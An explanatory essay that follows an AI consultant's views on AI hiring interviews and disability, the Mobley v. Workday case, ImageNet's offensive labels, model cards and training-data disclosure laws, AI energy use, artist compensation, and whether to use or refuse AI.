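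The format can be difficult for applicants even if no software scores their answers. A reporter for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had two minutes to answer each of three questions, with no small talk first. Priya Rathod of the job site Indeed advised applicants to be especially descriptive, because the machine would not pick up facial cues that an interviewer might notice. Harrod, who sometimes talks for twenty minutes to organize her thoughts, would have to answer briefly without nods or follow-up questions to guide her.

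Wilkins (2025), in *Understanding Video Interview Experiences and ADHD*, compared adults with and without ADHD in two versions of a recorded video interview, one designed partly to narrow the differences between the groups. In both versions, the adults with ADHD were more anxious and found the interview less fair and harder to use, but their performance did not differ significantly from that of the other adults. These results support Harrod's account of the experience more than her claim about penalties. They also suggest that applicants may experience stress that a hiring score doesn't reflect.

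The strongest evidence for AI interviews comes from a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). The interviewer was a voice agent, which Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review (*Are AI Interviews Better?*) combines three technologies. One turns the applicant's speech into text, a large language model processes the text and chooses the next question, and a third turns the question into speech. Unlike the reporter's recorded interview, the voice agent can follow up on an answer.

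Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters read or listened to the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants in the AI group received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. The AI interviews also produced more job-relevant information, and fewer applicants reported sex discrimination.

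Random assignment makes these results much better evidence about the average applicant than one person's bad interview. But an average can hide harm to a small group. About 8.7% of applicants in the human group received an offer, compared with about 9.7% in the AI group. Suppose 3% of applicants had a disability that halved their chance of an offer under the AI, from 8.7% to 4.35%. That would lower the overall rate by only 0.13 percentage points, too little to cancel the gain for everyone else. Researchers would have to know which applicants were disabled and compare their offer rates across the two groups to find such an effect.

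They often won't know, because many applicants keep a diagnosis private and others have never received one. Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* suggests some ways around this. One is to train a second model to predict who has ADHD from the first model's scores. If its predictions are accurate, the scores carry information about disability. Training and checking the second model still requires some people whose diagnosis is known. Another method groups people by behaviour, such as rapid typing or irregular clicking, and compares the groups' results. It needs no diagnoses, but a group of fast typists is only a rough proxy for people with ADHD.

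The experiment also left the hiring decision to people, whereas some employers let software reject applicants. Just Security describes how even a simple chatbot can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act this way. If it asks whether applicants finished high school and rejects anyone who answers no, it makes no exception for someone who could do the job but couldn't graduate because of a disability. Konopasky, a federal attorney, pointed out that the law exists to allow such exceptions, within reason.

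### Mobley v. Workday

An employer that buys such software can be liable for the discrimination it causes. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, tests whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, so a person probably had not read the application. Mobley argues that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. He does not need to prove that the company intended to discriminate.

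Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and she found that Workday could count as one if, as Mobley alleges, employers had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action. People aged 40 and over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 could ask to join. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period.

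Neither ruling found that Workday's tools discriminate. The collective action also covers only age, which employers can usually work out from an application. A disability claim would be harder to bring for a large group, because applicants have different conditions and a tool that disadvantages one may suit another.

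## Training data, disclosure and who should answer for harm

Anyone who wants to hold a company such as Workday responsible must first find out how its software works, and often only the company knows. When AI6P asked Harrod what she most wanted AI companies to disclose, she chose their training data. She wants to know roughly where it came from and who collected and labelled it, in a form as simple as a nutrition label. Users could then take a model's background into account, much as she considers a research institute's politics when she reads its studies.

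### Where ImageNet's insults came from

Harrod again uses ImageNet and its five-cent labels as her example. She said that many of the labelers lived in poorer countries, where a dollar goes further, and that knowing this would help users judge what to expect from a model trained on the pictures. The Art Newspaper (2019) also traced the collection's biases to the prejudices of its low-paid workers.

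The workers had less influence than this suggests, because they could accept a wrong picture but couldn't write a label. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains that ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and entered each one into image search engines, whose results were right only about 10% of the time. They then showed workers one category, its definition and a batch of pictures, and asked them to click on every picture that matched.

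Most of the insults therefore came from WordNet. *Excavating AI*, by Crawford and Paglen, describes a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini, labelled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop". ImageNet's makers had removed the words that WordNet marked as offensive, but they missed many others. Yang and colleagues had twelve graduate students review the 2,832 categories of people. The students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, and those categories contained 600,040 images. Only 158 of the remaining categories described something a photograph can show. Workers could not see whether a stranger was a philanthropist, so they were guessing when they accepted pictures for such words, and their stereotypes could enter the data.

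ImageNet's makers told Wired (2019) that offensive categories got in because the task was so large, with 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate images. Scale is a better excuse for stray pictures than for bad categories, since a dozen students could check all the categories of people.

Harrod may have conflated ImageNet with a 2015 Google Photos error when she spoke of a Black person labelled as a gorilla. The app had labelled the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). Two former employees later said that the training pictures included too few Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before its release, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The error did not require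 a labeller to apply an insulting label to anyone. Google responded by switching off the gorilla label, and eight years later the app still could not find gorillas in pictures.

Google needed more pictures of Black people, while ImageNet needed fewer categories. In 2021, ImageNet's makers released a version with only the 158 visible categories of people. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that only one of the 65 models they examined used this version, although 20 were newer than the release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the ImageNet website no longer offers. A company that disclosed only that it had trained on "ImageNet" would not reveal which version it had used.

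Harrod's concern for the workers doesn't depend on who caused the errors, because five cents is poor pay even for an accurate label. In her newsletter, she recommended *Code Dependent*, a book by the journalist Madhumita Murgia that reports on data labellers in Kenya and Bulgaria, among others.

### What model cards and dataset labels contain

Harrod tentatively credited the idea of nutrition facts for AI to Joy Buolamwini, Deb Raji and Meredith Whittaker, and said she would have to look up the studies. She was describing at least three proposals from 2018. Raji co-wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Buolamwini and Whittaker appear in the acknowledgements of *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). The food label comparison comes from *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), a project of the MIT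 Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Buolamwini was also at the Media Lab, which may explain the mix-up.

| Document | Main contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What the model is for, uses to avoid, how developers tested it, results for each group of people | Developers, buyers, policymakers, people the model affects |
| Datasheet | Why and how someone made the dataset, who did the work and for what pay, whether the people in it consented | Makers and users of datasets |
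| Dataset nutrition label | Source, size, missing entries, meaning of each variable, statistics, links with other data | Data specialists |

A model card is one or two pages long. It might warn that a program is unsuitable for very short texts or colour photographs. It also gives results for combinations of traits, such as age and sex together, because a good average for women can hide poor results for darker-skinned women, like those *Gender Shades* found.

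A developer can fill in a model card without meeting Harrod's main demand. Mitchell and colleagues included a section on training data but noted that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice". A datasheet comes closer to what she wants, since its questions cover how much crowdworkers were paid. The nutrition label has the simple look she has in mind, but Holland and colleagues designed it mainly for specialists and limited their prototype to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. Nobody can summarize a chatbot's training text in the same way, because it isn't arranged in columns and runs to billions of pages.

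### Why companies publish so little

Harrod told AI6P that such labels never became common because companies felt little pressure to provide them. Model cards came from academic research, where datasets like ImageNet were open to other researchers. Companies then overtook universities and kept their data private. OpenAI still publishes cards, but she compared them to privacy policies, 60-page documents that few people without an academic background can follow. She thought the difficulty could be partly deliberate and partly the result of a sincere attempt at scholarly detail.

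Model cards have spread among developers. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads. There is still no short version for the public.

Harrod also doubts that many people would read it, because she thinks few shoppers other than dieters read food labels. But Holland and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80% of US consumers said they looked at the nutrition label when choosing food, and about a third said they had stopped buying something because of it. People probably exaggerate such habits, but labels can also lead manufacturers to change their products. After US labels had to show trans fats from 2006, many food companies changed their recipes, which helped even shoppers who never read labels.

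Harrod expects that many large AI companies would lose customers if they made honest disclosures, and hopes that more trustworthy companies would take their place. She connected this with research linking low AI literacy to greater use of AI, almost certainly *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), which used data from several countries and six further studies. The abstract, reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2025), ends with the advice Harrod disliked, that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". She was probably responding to the same research in her newsletter issue "Selling The Magic of AI", which is about an article that "pissed me off" (as reproduced by Reletter).

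Harrod blamed the hype, but *Why Understanding AI Doesn’t Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It*, the researchers' own account on beSpacific, reports that people who knew less about AI thought it less capable and more ethically troubling. According to that account, they still used it more because it felt magical to watch a machine do something that seems to need a human. The result also compares different people, so it doesn't prove her further claim that individuals become choosier as they learn. Downes, in *Curmudgucation*, objects that the result depends entirely on how the researchers defined AI literacy. His doubt is reasonable because someone can know how a model works and still be poor at judging when to trust it.

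### Disclosure laws and the transparency index

Companies now face some of the legal pressure that Harrod found lacking. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must name their main public datasets and the websites from which they took the most material, but not individual works. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the company bought or licensed them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

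Both laws meet part of Harrod's demand, but neither requires companies to disclose what they paid their labellers. They also allow summaries that mean little to an ordinary reader. A specialist can infer a good deal about a chatbot's likely slant from a list of websites, but most users would need help to do so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the best comparison of companies before the California law took effect. It scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power they used. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average for the 13 companies as 41, which is still four points above the 2023 score. The researchers had added new companies and made several criteria stricter, so part of the fall reflects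 a harder test.

Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concluded that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide incentives. This agrees with Harrod's explanation. The index appeared four months after the European rule took effect, too early to judge whether the rule would change companies' behaviour.

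### Energy figures

Harrod called the lack of energy figures "almost a training data problem", because companies have no incentive to release either the figures or their training data. MIT Technology Review later encountered the same lack of disclosure during an investigation. According to FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* (2025), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said that companies disclose too little for anyone to reasonably project future energy demand.

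OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused to give the reporters useful figures, as Willison noted, so the reporters relied on measurements of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. A small Llama model used 114 joules per response and the largest used 6,706, about 59 times as much. An outsider who doesn't know the size of a company's model can therefore be far off when estimating its energy use.

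Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, replies that AI's energy use isn't a complete mystery, since outsiders know a lot about the machines that OpenAI uses. In a guide for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky concludes that a single chatbot message takes little energy. These estimates support Harrod's reply to critics that her own chatbot use does little damage, but they are much less informative about AI's total energy use.

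Companies have released some figures since her interview. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. But Material Tech's *Assessing AI's Energy Appetite* points out that Google left out the number of requests per day, which is needed to calculate Gemini's total. Willison (2026) considered a July 2025 report from the French company Mistral the best data available, though it did not separate the energy for training a model from the energy for running it. He also noted that coding agents can process many thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, for one task. The energy used for one chatbot message is therefore a poor guide to the energy used in a day's work with such an agent.

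Harrod thinks personal guilt is the wrong response. She told AI6P that most of a Western person's carbon footprint comes from food, transport and infrastructure, which are largely matters of policy. She takes local harm more seriously. When commenters tell her that the water a data centre evaporates will return as rain, she answers that the rain may not fall where the data centre took the water from.

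### Ownership and payment

Harrod takes the same approach to artists' work. She accepts criticism of someone who posts an AI-generated picture, but thinks people who object to the use of artists' work would achieve more by campaigning for laws on ownership and compensation. She likes the idea of tools such as Nightshade, which alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing, but doubts they will have much effect because so few artists use them that the altered pictures make up little of the training data.

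Harrod agrees that artists should be able to give consent and receive credit and payment, but she doubts that anyone can trace an image back to the people who should be paid. If a user asks for a picture in the style of Degas, the source is obvious. Otherwise it is hard to identify, because the model has adjusted its internal numbers slightly for each of a vast number of pictures, and no part of the result comes from just one of them.

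She is right that tracing is difficult, but a company can pay artists without doing it. It can pay for each work when adding it to the training data, or pay into a fund that a collecting society divides among its members, as bars do for the music they play. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement concerned the pirated copies, and nobody had to show which book had influenced which answer.

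Paying per work requires a record of which works the company used. The reporter Annie Gilbertson said in Passionfruit's *Hijacking YouTube* that her team spent weeks searching research papers and posts to find out which companies had trained AI on YouTube subtitles, and had probably not found them all. In the newsletter issue that linked to this investigation, Harrod wrote that she was very interested in royalty and licensing systems.

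She also wants companies to check their suppliers. She gave Adobe's Firefly as an example of an image generator trained with artists' permission. Her interviewer replied that some of Firefly's training images came from another generator, Midjourney. Harrod conceded that "the most ethical option is often still not particularly ethical", and said that companies should face more pressure and that many could try much harder.

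Harrod also demands that developers involve the communities they say they are helping, without exploiting them. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces to improve face recognition on its phones, and The New York Times reports that Google's contractors allegedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans. A more representative dataset would have reduced one harm to Black users, but collecting it this way took advantage of other people. Harrod did not say what fair involvement would require. At a minimum, people would need decent pay and a real chance to refuse, and probably some say in whether the product should exist, since she complains that many AI developers are solving problems nobody has.

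### Using AI or refusing it

Harrod is frustrated by people who oppose AI entirely. She told AI6P that opting out by ignoring the subject is "almost worse" than using the technology, because people need to know what they can change before they can change it. She also warned that strict opposition can quickly become ableist, since some disabled people benefit from these tools, as she does.

But someone can refuse AI and still follow it closely. The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno* urges musicians to avoid Suno, an AI music generator, because of how it works. It argues that Suno took the world's music without permission, now competes with the people who made it, and gets more material to imitate from artists who use the platform. If so, users who understand the harm still contribute to it. A law on ownership may also take years, while a boycott puts immediate pressure on a company, and Harrod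 herself says companies lack that pressure.

Harrod's case for staying informed doesn't address this objection because it applies only to people who stop paying attention. Her warning about ableism is a better reply to those who condemn every user, but a musician can boycott Suno without criticizing someone who needs a chatbot to organize their thoughts. Harrod also rejects tools whose ethics make her uncomfortable, largely avoids AI-generated images and has barely used Grok because of Elon Musk. She and an informed objector therefore disagree mainly about which products are bad enough to refuse.

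Harrod also earns money by helping people use AI. She charges $350 for an hour of advice and $140 for half an hour through *1-on-1 AI Clarity Hour with Jordan*. She says on her profile at the expert marketplace Intro that she has worked with YouTube, the Gates Foundation and Google on AI strategy. She told AI6P that she gets early access to most versions of Gemini because she knows people at Google DeepMind. She also announced affiliate links and possible advertisements in her newsletter's launch issue, and promised to label them.

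These interests give her a reason to prefer informed use of AI to refusal, since a person who gives up AI has little need for a consultant. She still criticizes the products. She called Gemini "a little bit wonky" while disclosing her access to it, and she says she often tells clients to use less AI. She advised one company with eight employees to cut its tools from 30 to six. Her main demand would also be inconvenient for Google, which would have to disclose much more about the data behind Gemini.
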